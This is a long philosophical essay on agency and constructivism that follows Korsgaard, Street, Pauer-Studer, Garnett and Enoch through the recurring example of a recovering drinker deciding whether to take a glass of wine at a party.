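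A defender of Korsgaard could say that the mother does act on a principle, because she is acting as this child's mother. This is partly right. If the agency sent the papers back the next day and she signed them without thinking that anything had changed, her refusal would look less like a decision and more like a failure of nerve. Her refusal commits her tomorrow as well, which is enough to distinguish her from a heap of passing impulses. But it commits her only with regard to one child, and love for a particular person could last a lifetime without committing her in every relevantly similar case. Korsgaard's argument may therefore show that a decision must commit the agent beyond the present moment, but it doesn't show that the commitment must cover all such cases.

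### From universal maxims to the moral law

Even if the argument against particularistic willing succeeds, it doesn't by itself show that agents must act morally, as Korsgaard said in 1999. It is meant to establish only the categorical imperative, which she distinguishes from the moral law. As Garnett quotes her, the categorical imperative is the law of acting only on maxims that one can will as universal laws. The moral law requires maxims that "all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system".

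She needs two further premises. The universal law has to cover all rational beings, and the reasons in it have to be public, which means roughly that one person's reasons also have force for other people. Her example shows why the first premise isn't enough. Two people want the same object, and one of them thinks he has a reason to shoot the other to get it. Universality commits him to thinking that the other has a reason to shoot him. If reasons are private, he can accept this and try to shoot first.

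Korsgaard uses the unity of a single life to argue that reasons are public. In a case from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard says he treats the reasons he will have later as obstacles, and so is at war with himself. To act as one person over time, he would have to give his future reasons some force now, and reasons with force across time are no longer merely private.

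Garnett answers with the example of a nobleman who thinks that each nobleman has reason to look after his own serfs. This reason is private, since it gives nobody else a reason to help those serfs. The young nobleman can still judge his older self by it, because the same standard applies to the older man, who would fail it if he kept the land. So a person can hold himself to the same standard over time without treating his reasons as public. Garnett also notes that even a very virtuous person might have to take precautions against her future self, for instance if she had good evidence that she would become unable to respond to some moral reasons.

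In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard returns to Kant's two attempts to find a foundation for the moral law and argues that a successful attempt must combine elements of both. Sharon Street, also a constructivist, denies that moral conclusions follow merely from being an agent who values things. At any rate, a ruthless person can act on universal maxims, and the argument against particularistic willing gives no reason to deny that his actions are his own.

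### Who does the constituting?

If people make themselves agents by acting, it seems that someone must already be an agent to perform her first action, in which case she doesn't need to make herself one. Korsgaard calls this the paradox of self-constitution.

Korsgaard answers that living things make themselves all the time, so we should not picture a craftsman and a finished product. A giraffe eats leaves and turns them into giraffe tissue, which keeps it the kind of animal that can eat leaves. It never finishes making itself and then starts being a giraffe. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, picks out this comparison and Korsgaard's description of self-constitution as an "endless activity". Being a person is likewise something one keeps doing, and each choice on principle helps to keep one a person who can choose.

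The giraffe comparison shows that something can sustain itself without existing before it starts doing so. It is less helpful for explaining how an agent begins, because a giraffe is produced by other giraffes and not by its own eating. Korsgaard's 2014 distinction between the two conceptions suggests a better answer for people. A small child is already a natural agent, moved by her desires and perceptions. She can move about and want things without first choosing on principle, and she can gradually start to govern what was already there. Garnett similarly suggests that what needs unifying is a "proto-agent" and not the agent herself.

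If constructivists adopt this solution, they must concede that doing something does not always require the unity of an agent who chooses on principle, since the proto-agent can already do things. Korsgaard accepts this, at least for other animals.

### How an animal acts

Korsgaard thinks other animals can act too. Kohler (2021) describes her view that instinct structures how an animal perceives the world, so that some things look to it like things to eat and others like things to run away from. Korsgaard calls this a primitively normative response. The animal's movements can go right or wrong by a standard it does not need to know about, because that standard is built into how things appear to it.

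Korsgaard has a reply to Frankfurt's argument from spiders. A walking spider moves according to its own instincts, whereas a boy who pulls its legs with strings imposes a movement on it. On Kohler's account, Korsgaard recognises two degrees of autonomy, and an animal has the lower degree because the principles that govern it come from its own nature. Spiders and people therefore both act when they move according to their own principles, but only people choose those principles.

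Garnett summarises Korsgaard as holding that other animals' instincts simply cause them to act, which makes the animals sound more passive than they are on Kohler's account. But Korsgaard does think the human mind is active in a way that other animals' minds are not, and her account of reasoning explains part of what she means. Conforming to a requirement is different from following it. Someone whose beliefs happen to fit the rules of logic conforms to them, but someone who works out what to believe follows them, as a cook follows a recipe by taking it as an instruction.

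Animals also show that a creature can act as a whole without choosing on principle, since a spider's instincts already fit together well enough to keep it alive. Korsgaard thinks human beings can't rely on instinct in this way, because we are aware of our desires and can ask whether to act on them. Once the woman has noticed her wish for wine and asked whether to act on it, the wish alone doesn't settle what she will do. But this explains her need for a principle only in cases where she notices the wish, which leaves open the possibility that some human behaviour resembles an animal's.

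### The woman at the party again

The jolt is a force working on the woman, so on Korsgaard's criterion she does nothing. When she thinks about the evening and concludes that one glass is worth it, the drinking is her own action, provided she doesn't treat her conclusion as good for this occasion only. If she thinks a rare evening with old friends justifies a glass, she has a principle that applies to other such evenings, and she has revised her resolution to make an exception for them. She may find a reason to revise it again the next morning. Korsgaard's criterion explains better than Bratman's theory how a short-lived decision can be fully hers, because it concerns how she treated her reason when she acted, not how long she went on accepting it.

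Suppose instead that she would have dismissed the same reason at any other party and saw no need to explain how this one differed. Then she was hardly treating it as a reason, and what looked like a decision may just have been the craving causing her to drink. Watson tried to separate these possibilities by asking what she would say in a cool moment. Korsgaard asks what else she was committed to when she drank, although the woman might find this just as hard to know.

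The craving case can be read in two ways. If the craving moved her hand without her assent, it was a force working in her, and the drinking was not her action. But she knew what she was doing and gave in, which suggests that she assented to the craving even though she wished it would go away. In Plato's terms, appetite made a proposal and reason accepted it. The action is then attributable to her, but Korsgaard, who would call it defective, has to explain how an action can fall short of the standard that makes it an action. This second reading seems closer to the truth than Frankfurt's view that the addict can disclaim the force that moves him. It also fits Mele's observation that people who act on motives they disown still take part in what they do.

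The absent-minded sip is a problem for her view. The woman didn't notice the glass, so she never asked herself any question, and by this criterion the sip seems to belong with the jolt. A possible defence is that a person can authorise a habit in advance, as a city authorises clerks to issue licences without asking the rulers each time. This works for somebody who has considered her habit of drinking at parties and is happy with it. But the woman withdrew her authorisation when she made her resolution, and the habit continued without it.

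She might also be acting as an animal does, but from twenty years of habit instead of instinct. She saw the glass as something to drink from, and she drank. That would explain why the sip seems to be something she did even though it expresses so little of her. This is probably Korsgaard's best answer, but it would require her to accept that an adult human can act in the lower degree as well as the higher.

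### Does acting on principle take too much thought?

Hornsby describes a woman who buys an evening paper on her way to the bus without reflecting on her desire for it or consulting any principle. If Korsgaard's theory implied that she wasn't acting, we should reject it. But the theory only requires her to endorse the desire through reason, and she can do that without any inner debate, as Plato's thirsty man can with his thirst. She can also act on a principle without consulting it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without reciting it. If the newsagent had raised the price to twenty pounds, she would have walked on, which suggests that she was treating the paper as worth having at a certain price and not just reaching for it.

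Pendlebury reports that some critics object to the idea of "stepping back" from a desire, even when it happens quickly, because it makes a person's desires look like alien, brute impulses that have nothing to do with her rational mind. The woman doesn't usually meet her wish for a newspaper as if a stranger had suggested it. Several of these critics think Korsgaard doesn't mean to describe desires this way. According to Fix, stepping back is simply reflecting on one's practical reasoning to make it explicit. That reading makes Korsgaard's theory much less demanding, but it also makes the division between appetite and reason less important, and her comparison with a city depends on that division.

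Berdini (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, argues that people with disorders of agency are genuine agents and that Korsgaard's norms are neither necessary nor sufficient to account for what they do. She wants a theory on which agency comes in degrees and depends partly on how other people treat the agent, and she draws on Hanna Pickard's clinical idea of holding patients responsible without blaming them. *Agency and Responsibility* also finds Korsgaard's account of agency too restrictive, and argues that it can't explain responsibility because it can't explain irrational or immoral action.

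Much of this criticism would be weaker if Korsgaard held that only fully human action requires the agent to act as a whole, and allowed that people do many things in a less unified way. Her remarks about animals already suggest this view. She would have to give up the claim that a person who falls short of unity does nothing at all, but that claim is hard to believe about someone who lifts a glass and drinks from it.

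Frankfurt's mother is harder to accommodate, because she isn't acting in a lesser way. She has thought about her choice for a long time, and when she keeps her child, she seems to act as wholeheartedly as anyone could. If she acts as a whole, it seems to be because she values this child so much, and it is not obvious that valuing something requires a principle that covers anything else.

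## How must desires, values and reasons fit together?

The mother who cannot sign the adoption papers values this particular child and may have no opinion about what other mothers should do. Sharon Street's constructivism can accommodate her, because Street requires less than Korsgaard does of someone who values something. For Street, a consideration is a reason for an agent when that follows from within the agent's practical standpoint, meaning everything the agent takes to be a reason.

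Street set out the view in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008). Under the definition Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint" of her other judgements about reasons. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that this depends on what follows from the person's judgements and the facts, whether or not she works it out. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street accordingly stopped defining the view by a procedure and defined it by the practical standpoint instead. In a 2012 paper, she contrasts this "Humean" constructivism with Kantian versions and says that things are ultimately valuable because we value them.

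Street imagines two simple creatures, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Each comes across a plant without knowing that it is poisonous. The first creature has a reason not to eat the plant, and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither creature's value is mistaken, because the creature has no other values to judge it by. But the first creature would be mistaken if it thought that it should eat the plant. Street can therefore say that agents are often wrong about their reasons, even though she denies that anything is valuable independently of agents.

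### What valuing requires

Street treats valuing something and judging that one has a reason as the same thing, and she thinks that some combinations of attitudes don't amount to either. In Greif's example, Joe says that he must be home before midnight. He knows that he can only get there by catching the last train, and with both thoughts clearly in mind he says that he has no reason at all to catch it. Street would say that Joe doesn't really judge that he must get home, rather than calling him irrational, much as we would say that someone without children isn't a parent, rather than calling them a bad one.

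Unlike valuing something, desiring it does not require seeing any reason to pursue it. Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint can keep wanting to drink it while seeing no reason to open the can.

This requirement is weaker than it may sound. If Joe doesn't know that the train is his only way home, he can value getting home without seeing any reason to catch the train, though on Street's view he still has one. If he knows but thinks the fare outrageous, he can still see some reason to pay it. And if he sees that he has a reason to catch the train but stays in the bar, he has met the requirement, because it concerns only what he judges.

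Street has to present this as a truth about what valuing is. If it were a demand that valuers ought to meet, it would be a norm that held independently of anyone's standpoint, and she denies that such norms exist. Greif reports Bratman's worry that philosophers, including Street, formulate the requirement in different ways. Some versions apply only to ends the agent has conclusive reason to pursue, and others to any end the agent has some reason to pursue. If the requirement were simply part of the concept of valuing, we might expect its content to be clearer. But concepts can be vague, and Joe fails to meet the requirement on any of these formulations.

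### The woman's standpoint, written out

Suppose that the woman at the party has the following attitudes:

1. She judges that she has conclusive reason to be a mother her children can rely on.
2. She judges that she has some reason to enjoy the evening with her friends.
3. She craves wine, but she doesn't think that the pleasure of drinking it gives her any reason to drink.

Suppose also that if she drinks tonight, she will soon be drinking as she used to, and her children won't be able to rely on her. She can enjoy the evening just as much without wine.

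Staying sober tonight is then a necessary means to being a reliable mother, so her first attitude gives her a reason to stay sober. Her second attitude gives her no reason to drink, since the wine would add nothing to the evening. Her craving gives her none either, because it is a desire and not a judgement about reasons. So she ought to stay sober, and this would be true even if she believed one glass would do no harm. This derivation fits the proposal in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* that a person ought to do something if her evaluative attitudes entail it.

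If only the third attitude changes, so that she thinks the pleasure of a glass is worth having, she has some reason to drink but still has her reason to stay sober. For Street, which reason is stronger depends on which judgement is more deeply hers. If being a reliable mother both supports and is supported by most of the other things she cares about, she still ought to stay sober.

Finally, suppose she also stops caring whether her children can rely on her, and nothing else she values depends on her staying sober. She then has a reason to drink and no reason not to, although her children need her just as much as before. In *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, Barros (2019), who defends a version of Street's view, emphasises that no reasons for particular actions follow from valuing as such. We can't work out whether the woman should drink until we know what she in particular values.

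### Five relations between attitudes

Philosophers have held that an agent's attitudes must be related in certain ways before we can attribute values to that agent. The same question arises for nonhuman systems, and researchers have tested language models for some of these relations.

Means-end coherence is the least controversial requirement. Street requires it of valuing, Bratman requires it of plans, and Korsgaard thinks it is part of being a rational agent. Without it, an agent's supposed end would make no difference to what else the agent thought worth doing, and we would have little reason to say the agent valued that end.

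Consistency comes in a weak form and a strong one. Street requires only that nobody simultaneously and with full awareness judge both that she has a reason to do something and that she has no reason to do it. If someone seemed to judge both, we couldn't say what her view was. Bratman requires that a person's plans be able to succeed together, since otherwise they couldn't guide her through the day. Values don't have to be consistent this strongly, because a smoker can value both his health and his cigarettes.

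Decision theorists usually require a complete ranking, in which, for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Valuing things doesn't seem to require that much. Without a ranking, Kevin in Franklin's example couldn't settle how to spend his summer, but he still valued both his family and philosophy.

Bratman also requires plans to be stable over time, but Street's work suggests that a standpoint can exist without much stability. She discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so he happily schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday and bitterly regrets it when Tuesday comes. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. Each self could still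 have a coherent standpoint while it lasted, but we couldn't attribute to the man a lasting resolution about his health, as we can to the woman at the party.

The last relation is responsiveness to new information. Barros quotes Christian List and Philip Pettit's definition of an agent as a system that has states representing the world and states motivating it to act, and that can process these states and act on them. Street's view implies something similar about valuing. If the creature learnt that the plant was poisonous and still saw no reason to avoid it, it would not be valuing its survival. If nothing a system learnt ever affected how it pursued a supposed goal, we could describe its movements just as well without mentioning the goal.

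List and Pettit's definition doesn't mention consciousness. Barros thinks moral agents must also experience considerations as reasons for what they do. If he is right, a system could have all five relations among its states and still not be a moral agent.

### From a standpoint to an action

These relations help to explain what makes a set of attitudes a standpoint, but they don't explain what makes a particular action flow from it. Suppose the woman is about to drink when her friend stumbles and knocks the glass out of her hand. She stays sober, which her standpoint gives her reason to do, but she hasn't acted. Or suppose she puts the glass down because there is a fly in it. This time she does act, and does what she has most reason to do, but her concern for her children plays no part in it. Street's theory specifies the woman's normative reasons. But her refusal flows from her standpoint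 only if what she values also supplies her motivating reason and leads her to refuse in the right way, so Davidson's problem about the climber remains.

Barros revises Watson's theory by identifying the agent with her coherent values, and he hopes that coherence will stop the regress that Frankfurt faced. We might be able to use coherence to identify which values are the woman's own, but not to determine whether one of them made her put down the glass. People can also act on values that fit badly with their other judgements, as Huckleberry Finn does when he lies to protect Jim.

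### Soup, salad and cigarettes

Agents often value things they can't have together. In one of Street's examples, someone judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Street says the judgement about a long life takes priority because it is more deeply hers.

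Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, describes a conflict that this doesn't resolve. Someone at a café judges both that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. She is fully aware that she can't have both, and she holds neither judgement deeply. On Street's view, such a direct contradiction means she hasn't really made either judgement. So she seems to have no reason to have either dish, although both are cheap, filling and pleasant.

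She judges that she ought to have something for lunch, but the soup is not a necessary means to that end, since the salad would do as well. To derive a reason for each dish from her judgment, Street would need a further principle that people have a reason to take any sufficient means to their ends. Levy objects that killing oneself is a sufficient means to ending one's hunger, and most people judge that they have no reason at all to do that.

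Barros suggests that the agent has a reason to escape her paralysis, and so a reason to choose at random. This may be enough, because if soup and salad are the only options, having one of them is a necessary means to having lunch, and Street can at least say that the agent has a reason to have one or the other. Levy would answer that being pleasant and filling still ought to count in the soup's favour, and most of us would agree. But the case requires someone who contradicts herself with full awareness and doesn't already treat those features as reasons, and it isn't clear how much weight we should give our intuitions about such a person.

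Greif's objection concerns a more ordinary conflict. A smoker who values both his health and his cigarettes could start from his health and conclude that he shouldn't smoke, or start from smoking and conclude that he needn't live so long. Street says he should start from the value he holds more strongly. Greif replies that someone who starts from the weaker value is still valuing, though perhaps badly. If so, Street's priority rule isn't part of what valuing is, and she has to explain where it comes from.

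Barros's account of depth suggests an answer. A value is deeply held when it is closely connected with many of the agent's other values, so that giving it up would require changes elsewhere. Priority would then depend on the structure of the standpoint rather than on a rule for choosing where to begin. The woman's drinking may not be deeply held in this sense, even though it has shaped twenty years of her life, because only her judgements about reasons belong to her standpoint. Her drinking may be connected with many habits but very few judgements about what is worth doing. Street would still have to explain why the better connected value should prevail, and saying that it is more the agent's own does not obviously explain this.

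### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard objects to constructivism by imagining an emperor, Caligula, who wants to inflict as much suffering as he can. Caligula makes no factual mistakes, and his values are perfectly consistent. Street's theory implies that he has most reason to torture people.

Street accepts this and tries to make it less shocking. Real people who do terrible things usually have other values that count against what they do, and they are often misinformed. She thinks our intuitions about someone who lacks all such values become less firm once we picture him in detail. She makes a similar point about an imaginary anorexic who values a trim figure above her life, is under no illusions, and has no deeper values that would make this seem foolish to her. Street says that after long talks with such a person, we might tell her to go for it.

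It is harder to imagine saying this to Caligula, because his consistency would harm other people. Street's defenders can reply that his reason to torture gives nobody else a reason to approve of it or allow it. Most of us value other people's safety, so we have excellent reasons to stop him.

This explains how we should treat Caligula, but Gibbard objects that Caligula himself has a reason to stop. Anyone sure of that should reject Street's theory of normative reasons. She could still be right about what makes a set of attitudes an agent's standpoint, since Caligula's cruelty is fully his own.

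### Mistakes that change what is true

Greif also argues that Street's theory blurs the distinction between truth and error. Suppose the woman reasons badly and concludes that being a reliable mother doesn't fit with her other values, although it does. She gives up that value, and it follows from her new standpoint that she has a reason to drink. On Street's theory, her mistake has made it true that she should drink, when previously she should not have.

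Street can say that the woman made a mistake when she gave up the value, because her standpoint at the time supported keeping it. On any theory, mistakes can change a person's reasons. A traveller who boards the wrong train has a reason to get off at a station where he would otherwise have no reason to stop. His destination is still the same, and it explains both why boarding that train was a mistake and why he should now get off. But if the woman gives up enough of her values, she may have none left that would let her recognise her mistake.

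It can also be unclear whether someone has made a mistake or changed his values. Street describes a smoker, Alex, who has projects planned for his seventies and gives his future health too little weight by his own standards. Greif asks what we should say if Alex understands this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. He may be underestimating how much his health matters to him, or it may now matter to him less. Greif thinks Street can't distinguish these possibilities and so isn't entitled to say that Alex is mistaken.

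This seems too quick. If Alex goes on saving for his projects and is frightened by every cough, he probably still values his health as much as before. If he abandons the projects too, he has probably changed. One decision is often too little evidence to tell whether someone's values have changed, but that doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter. Greif can still fairly ask Street to say what the difference consists in.

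His argument about regret is harder to answer. Suppose Alex was a member of the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. If he was not misinformed at the time, and none of his other values counted decisively against his racism, Street's theory implies that he had no conclusive reason not to join. Yet when Alex says he was wrong to join, he seems to mean that he should not have joined even then, whereas a constructivist might say that he is judging his past by the values he has now.

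### Reasons and other people

Street and Korsgaard both think that reasons depend on the standpoint of an agent who values things, and that such an agent must be committed to the means to her ends. But Korsgaard also argues that anyone who wills an end must will a universal law, and ultimately the moral law, so Caligula's own agency would commit him to respecting other people. Street thinks that no particular values follow from being an agent, so her theory can't show that every agent has moral reasons.

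*Practical Reason Not as Such* looks between these positions for features of our psychology that shape our actions but belong neither to practical reason in general nor to anyone's particular values. Its first example is Igor, who challenges a man to a duel after being insulted. Igor's end and his belief about how to achieve it only partly explain what he does. If that is right, even a complete list of his values would leave out something that influences how he acts.

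Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, objects that theories that start from an individual's standpoint struggle to account for what people owe each other. Someone who promises himself that he will smile at strangers breaks his promise if he scowls at one, but he doesn't wrong the stranger, whereas he does wrong a friend if he breaks a promise to that friend. Samuel's main target is Korsgaard, for whom obligations to others seem to derive from what an agent must do to constitute herself. He doesn't claim to have refuted her, but suspects that this worry lies behind much of the dissatisfaction with her theory.

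The complaint also applies to Street. In the derivation above, the woman has a reason to stay sober because she values being a reliable mother. If she drinks, she fails by her own standard, but her children could say that she has let them down and that they had a claim on her whether or not she cared. Street can reply that the woman may value her children as people with claims of their own, not just as occasions for being a good mother. But if they have a claim on her only because she values them in this way, she can cancel it by ceasing to care.

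Samuel proposes that being an agent consists partly in recognising other agents and being recognised by them, an idea that goes back to Fichte and Hegel. Korsgaard thinks an agent is able to recognise others if it meets any, whereas Fichte thinks a person becomes an agent by being called on by someone else. Samuel doesn't expect to derive a complete morality from mutual recognition, and thinks it more promising to look at how recognition develops in actual forms of social life.

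As a theory of everything that can act, this would be hard to believe, since a spider walks across a table without anyone's recognition. It is more plausible as an account of agents who can owe things to each other and so be accountable. We may need to mention the woman's children to explain why she must answer to them for drinking, but not to explain why the drinking is hers.

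## How can an agent act badly or against its own judgement?

When the woman drinks because of a craving she disowns, she acts against her own judgement about what would be best, which philosophers call weakness of will. Her children can hold her to account for drinking only if drinking was something she did. But if a movement is an action only when the right principles unify the agent, it is hard to see how her drinking could be an action. Garnett states the difficulty as a short argument. Irrational action violates the principles of practical reason. If those principles are constitutive of action, nothing that violates them is an action. It follows that nobody ever acts irrationally, which is plainly false.

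Korsgaard counts moral principles among the principles of practical reason, so the argument also applies to wrongdoing. It would imply that a thief has not really stolen anything, and that the wrongness of the theft excuses him.

Two of Korsgaard's claims make the problem worse. She holds that whatever results from choice is an action, because "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action". But as Garnett reads her, someone who "chooses" irrationally fails to make herself an agent, and so doesn't choose anything. If the woman at the party chose to drink, the first claim implies that she acted, but the second suggests that she never chose. Korsgaard can keep both claims only if people can partly succeed in being agents.

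### A bad house is still a house

Korsgaard argues that agents can act badly. A house has to give shelter, and for that it needs walls and a roof. Somebody who builds one with a leaking roof has built a bad house, and the result is a heap of materials instead of a house only when the defects become extreme. Similarly, a bad action is a defective one that does a poor job of making its agent a unified person. *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) reports Korsgaard's claim that unifying oneself "admits of degrees".

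This account sensibly implies that the woman acted, but acted badly. Her drinking was an action because she knew what she was doing and took effective means to do it. It was a bad action, by a standard that applies to her as an agent, because she acted on a desire that she rejected. We can criticise her for drinking only if the drinking was her own action.

Garnett doubts that Korsgaard is entitled to this answer. According to Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing, a person either wills her maxim as a universal law or is a mere heap of impulses. The argument doesn't explain how someone could be halfway between the two. Garnett thinks Korsgaard introduces degrees of unity by changing what she means by "unity". At first, a person is unified if she has any constitution, but later, how unified she is depends on how well her constitution holds her together.

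A constitution can work more or less well, but Korsgaard would need a new argument to show that being well held together is part of being an agent. It might just be a good quality for an agent to have, like being clever or agile. Being clumsy doesn't make someone a defective agent. Garnett also points out that things can be unified in one way and disunified in another. The architect Frank Gehry deliberately gave his house in Santa Monica a disunified look, and it would be silly to call the house defective on the grounds that houses need unity.

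It is hard to say which kind of unity Korsgaard has in mind, as one of her examples shows. Jeremy, a student, sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. A book in a shop window attracts him, but before he reaches it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, and he leaves before the beer comes. By then he is in too much pain to study. Korsgaard says that each of his impulses undercuts the one before, which leaves him almost incapable of effective action.

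Garnett replies that Jeremy follows his principle perfectly, since his principle is to do whatever he most wants at the time. The failure of his evening doesn't seem to be the trouble either, because he could have had the same miserable evening by making a reasonable decision at every point. Suppose, for example, that the book is a rare edition he has long wanted to give his father, and that he is in love with the friend. Steadiness can't be the measure of unity either, because Korsgaard thinks a tyrant who single-mindedly pursues power is even less unified than Jeremy.

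Pauer-Studer makes a related objection about wickedness. People who do evil often reflect carefully on how to achieve their ends, and they may be thoroughly unified. Someone who spends two years planning a fraud, resisting every temptation to spend the money too soon, seems much more unified than the woman with the glass, yet the fraud is the worse act. So the comparison with a bad house works fairly well for weakness of will, where the agent is divided, but badly for wrongdoing in general.

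Another of Korsgaard's answers is that wrongdoers give themselves the wrong law. Following Plato, she describes people whose governing principle is honour, prudence, doing whatever they want, or a single obsession. Pauer-Studer objects that this conflicts with Korsgaard's argument for morality, according to which the law of an autonomous will simply is the categorical imperative. If so, an autonomous person has no other law to choose. In any case, this answer wouldn't apply to the woman, who has not adopted her craving as a law.

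### Breaking the rules without leaving the game

Pauer-Studer's own solution relies on distinguishing two ways rules work. Constitutive rules make a practice what it is, and anyone who rejects them is no longer taking part. Regulative rules guide participants, who can break them without calling them into question. The same rule can do both. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and the game goes on. If she keeps doing it, he will eventually conclude that she has stopped playing chess.

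On this view, the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality but not of agency. Pauer-Studer gives priority to Kant's formulation that tells us to act as members of a "realm of ends", a community whose members respect one another and live under common laws. Nobody can reject that idea altogether and remain a moral agent. But Kant also offers tests for particular maxims, such as whether everyone could act on them and whether they treat other people merely as means. A person may apply these tests, see that her maxim fails, and act on it anyway. She then breaks a regulative rule but remains a member of the moral community. Even somebody who rejects the whole practice loses only his moral identity and can still act.

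Pauer-Studer illustrates the advantage of this view with a case that G. A. Cohen raised against Korsgaard. An ideal Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour. He reflects on his impulses and rejects those that the code forbids, so he seems to govern himself as well as anyone. Korsgaard accepted that his obligations to the code were real, but said that he would give it up if he reflected far enough on the value of his own humanity. She conceded that this depends on "how much of the light of reflection is on". Pauer-Studer answers that the force of moral principles can't depend on how much a Mafioso reflects. On Pauer-Studer's account, his killings are entirely his own actions, and morality condemns them whether or not he ever sees this.

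The drawback is that she can't show that everyone who acts is already committed to morality. She accepts this and instead offers reasons for making the commitment. Other people's actions affect us, and without principles that oblige them to respect us, we would be subject to their arbitrary wills. She thinks nobody could reasonably reject these reasons, but people can be unreasonable and still act.

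Suppose the woman promised her children she would stay sober. When she drinks, she breaks a moral rule that she still accepts, and Pauer-Studer's account explains how she can do this and be blamed for it. But if she made her resolution privately and owes it to nobody, she may break no moral rule, though she still acts against her own judgement. Pauer-Studer's proposal concerns wrongdoing and doesn't address this case.

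It could perhaps be extended by treating "Do what you judge best" as a rule that guides agents but that they can break on particular occasions. If a person's judgements about what to do never affected what she did, we would doubt that she was making such judgements. But we have no reason to doubt this of the woman because she drank on one evening, especially if she turned down a glass the week before. This extension keeps what is attractive in the idea that rational principles are constitutive of agency, without implying that she stops being an agent whenever she falls short of them.

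### An ordinary action with a poor pedigree

The causal theory of action has less trouble with weakness of will, since it already counts the woman's drinking out of craving as an intentional action. She judged it better not to drink, but this judgement did not have its usual effect. A causalist would criticise how her action came about.

To say this, a causalist has to deny that people always do what they most want and always most want what they judge best. If both were true, nobody could freely do anything they judged to be worse. Watson's examples already give us good reason to think that the strength of a person's desires doesn't always match her values.

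Another difficulty is that, according to Davidson, when an agent's reasons explain an action, there was from the agent's point of view "something to be said for the action" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Yet the woman sees nothing good in the wine, just as Davidson's man sees nothing good in his can of paint. The best reply is probably that very little needs to be said for an action. The wine would at least relieve the woman's craving, and she can count this in favour of drinking even if she thinks it a bad reason to break her resolution.

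A causalist should also distinguish weakness from compulsion, since in both cases a desire prevails over a judgement. Suppose a woman keeps drinking although she judges that she should stop. One test is whether anything would have stopped her. If she would have put the glass down had her daughter walked in, she had some control over her drinking and was merely weak. If she would have gone on drinking whatever happened, she was compelled and it would be much less fair to blame her, though she might still be drinking intentionally.

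This account is convincing about whether she acted, but it explains less about why the action's pedigree is poor. A strong desire can cause an action just as well as a sober judgement can, and if we say that she ought to have followed her judgement, we are applying a standard that the causal theory doesn't supply. The standard can't be that people should always act on their judgement, because Huckleberry Finn and Frankfurt's mother both act against theirs, and what they do seems to express them very well. A causalist could say that the woman's drinking has a poor pedigree because it conflicts with her policies, or with what she most deeply values, but would then be borrowing from Bratman or Watson.

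### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard hoped to show that the standard comes with being an agent, so nobody who acts can escape it. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues that this strategy can't work even if constitutivists are right about what agency is. The rules of chess determine which move is correct, but they give a player no reason to make that move unless she has a reason to play chess. If the building is about to collapse, she should stop playing and leave. Similarly, Enoch thinks the constitutive standards of agency give a person reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.

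Enoch imagines someone who tells Korsgaard, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that constitutes agency, which in Korsgaard's theory is to constitute oneself. If someone told the woman at the party that drinking made her a defective agent, she might likewise answer that she would rather have the wine. Enoch objects that Korsgaard could persuade her only by giving her a reason to be an agent, and that this reason could not come from the nature of agency.

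Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two respects. It has a wider jurisdiction, because playing any game, or deciding to stop, is an exercise of agency. It is also "closed" under reflection. A chess player can step away from the board to consider whether the game is worth playing, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons for doing something, which is what agents do. So a shmagent who asks for a reason is already taking part in agency, even though he claims to stand outside it. A creature that was truly indifferent to agency might produce the same sounds, but it would not be asking for a reason.

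Enoch foresaw that constitutivists might call agency inescapable, and suggested that someone could take part in it under protest, without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero answers that a person forced to play chess at gunpoint can merely pretend to play, by making legal moves without trying to win. But pretending is itself an intentional action, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent. He allows that people can find it hard to meet the standards of agency, and that weak-willed people find it harder than most, but he doesn't think this makes agency optional.

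In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) also defends constitutivism, but he denies that agency is inescapable. He criticises Korsgaard's remark about choosing not to act, since people can stop acting without choosing to, for example by falling asleep. They can also stop on purpose by taking a pill. Taking the pill is an action, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, any more than Silverstein's office is a prison because he has to do something in it, such as stand up, before he can leave. So even if every choice results in an action, it doesn't follow that we have no alternative to acting.

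Garnett objects to what Korsgaard infers from the remark about choice, though he doesn't dispute the remark itself. Korsgaard still has to show that acting commits the woman to more than minimal unity, even if she can't avoid acting.

Silverstein's own reply develops Velleman's point in *How We Get Along* (2009) that the question "Why be an agent?" is ambiguous. An agent might ask it about herself, as when she wonders whether to have a general anaesthetic. This question makes sense, and she can answer it using the norms of agency. Those norms may even give her reason to stop being an agent for a while, just as a person whose only aim was pleasure might do better by not always pursuing it. The question might instead be about what a non-agent has reason to do. Silverstein thinks this makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. A sleeping woman has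 no reason to wake up, since waking up isn't something she could do for a reason.

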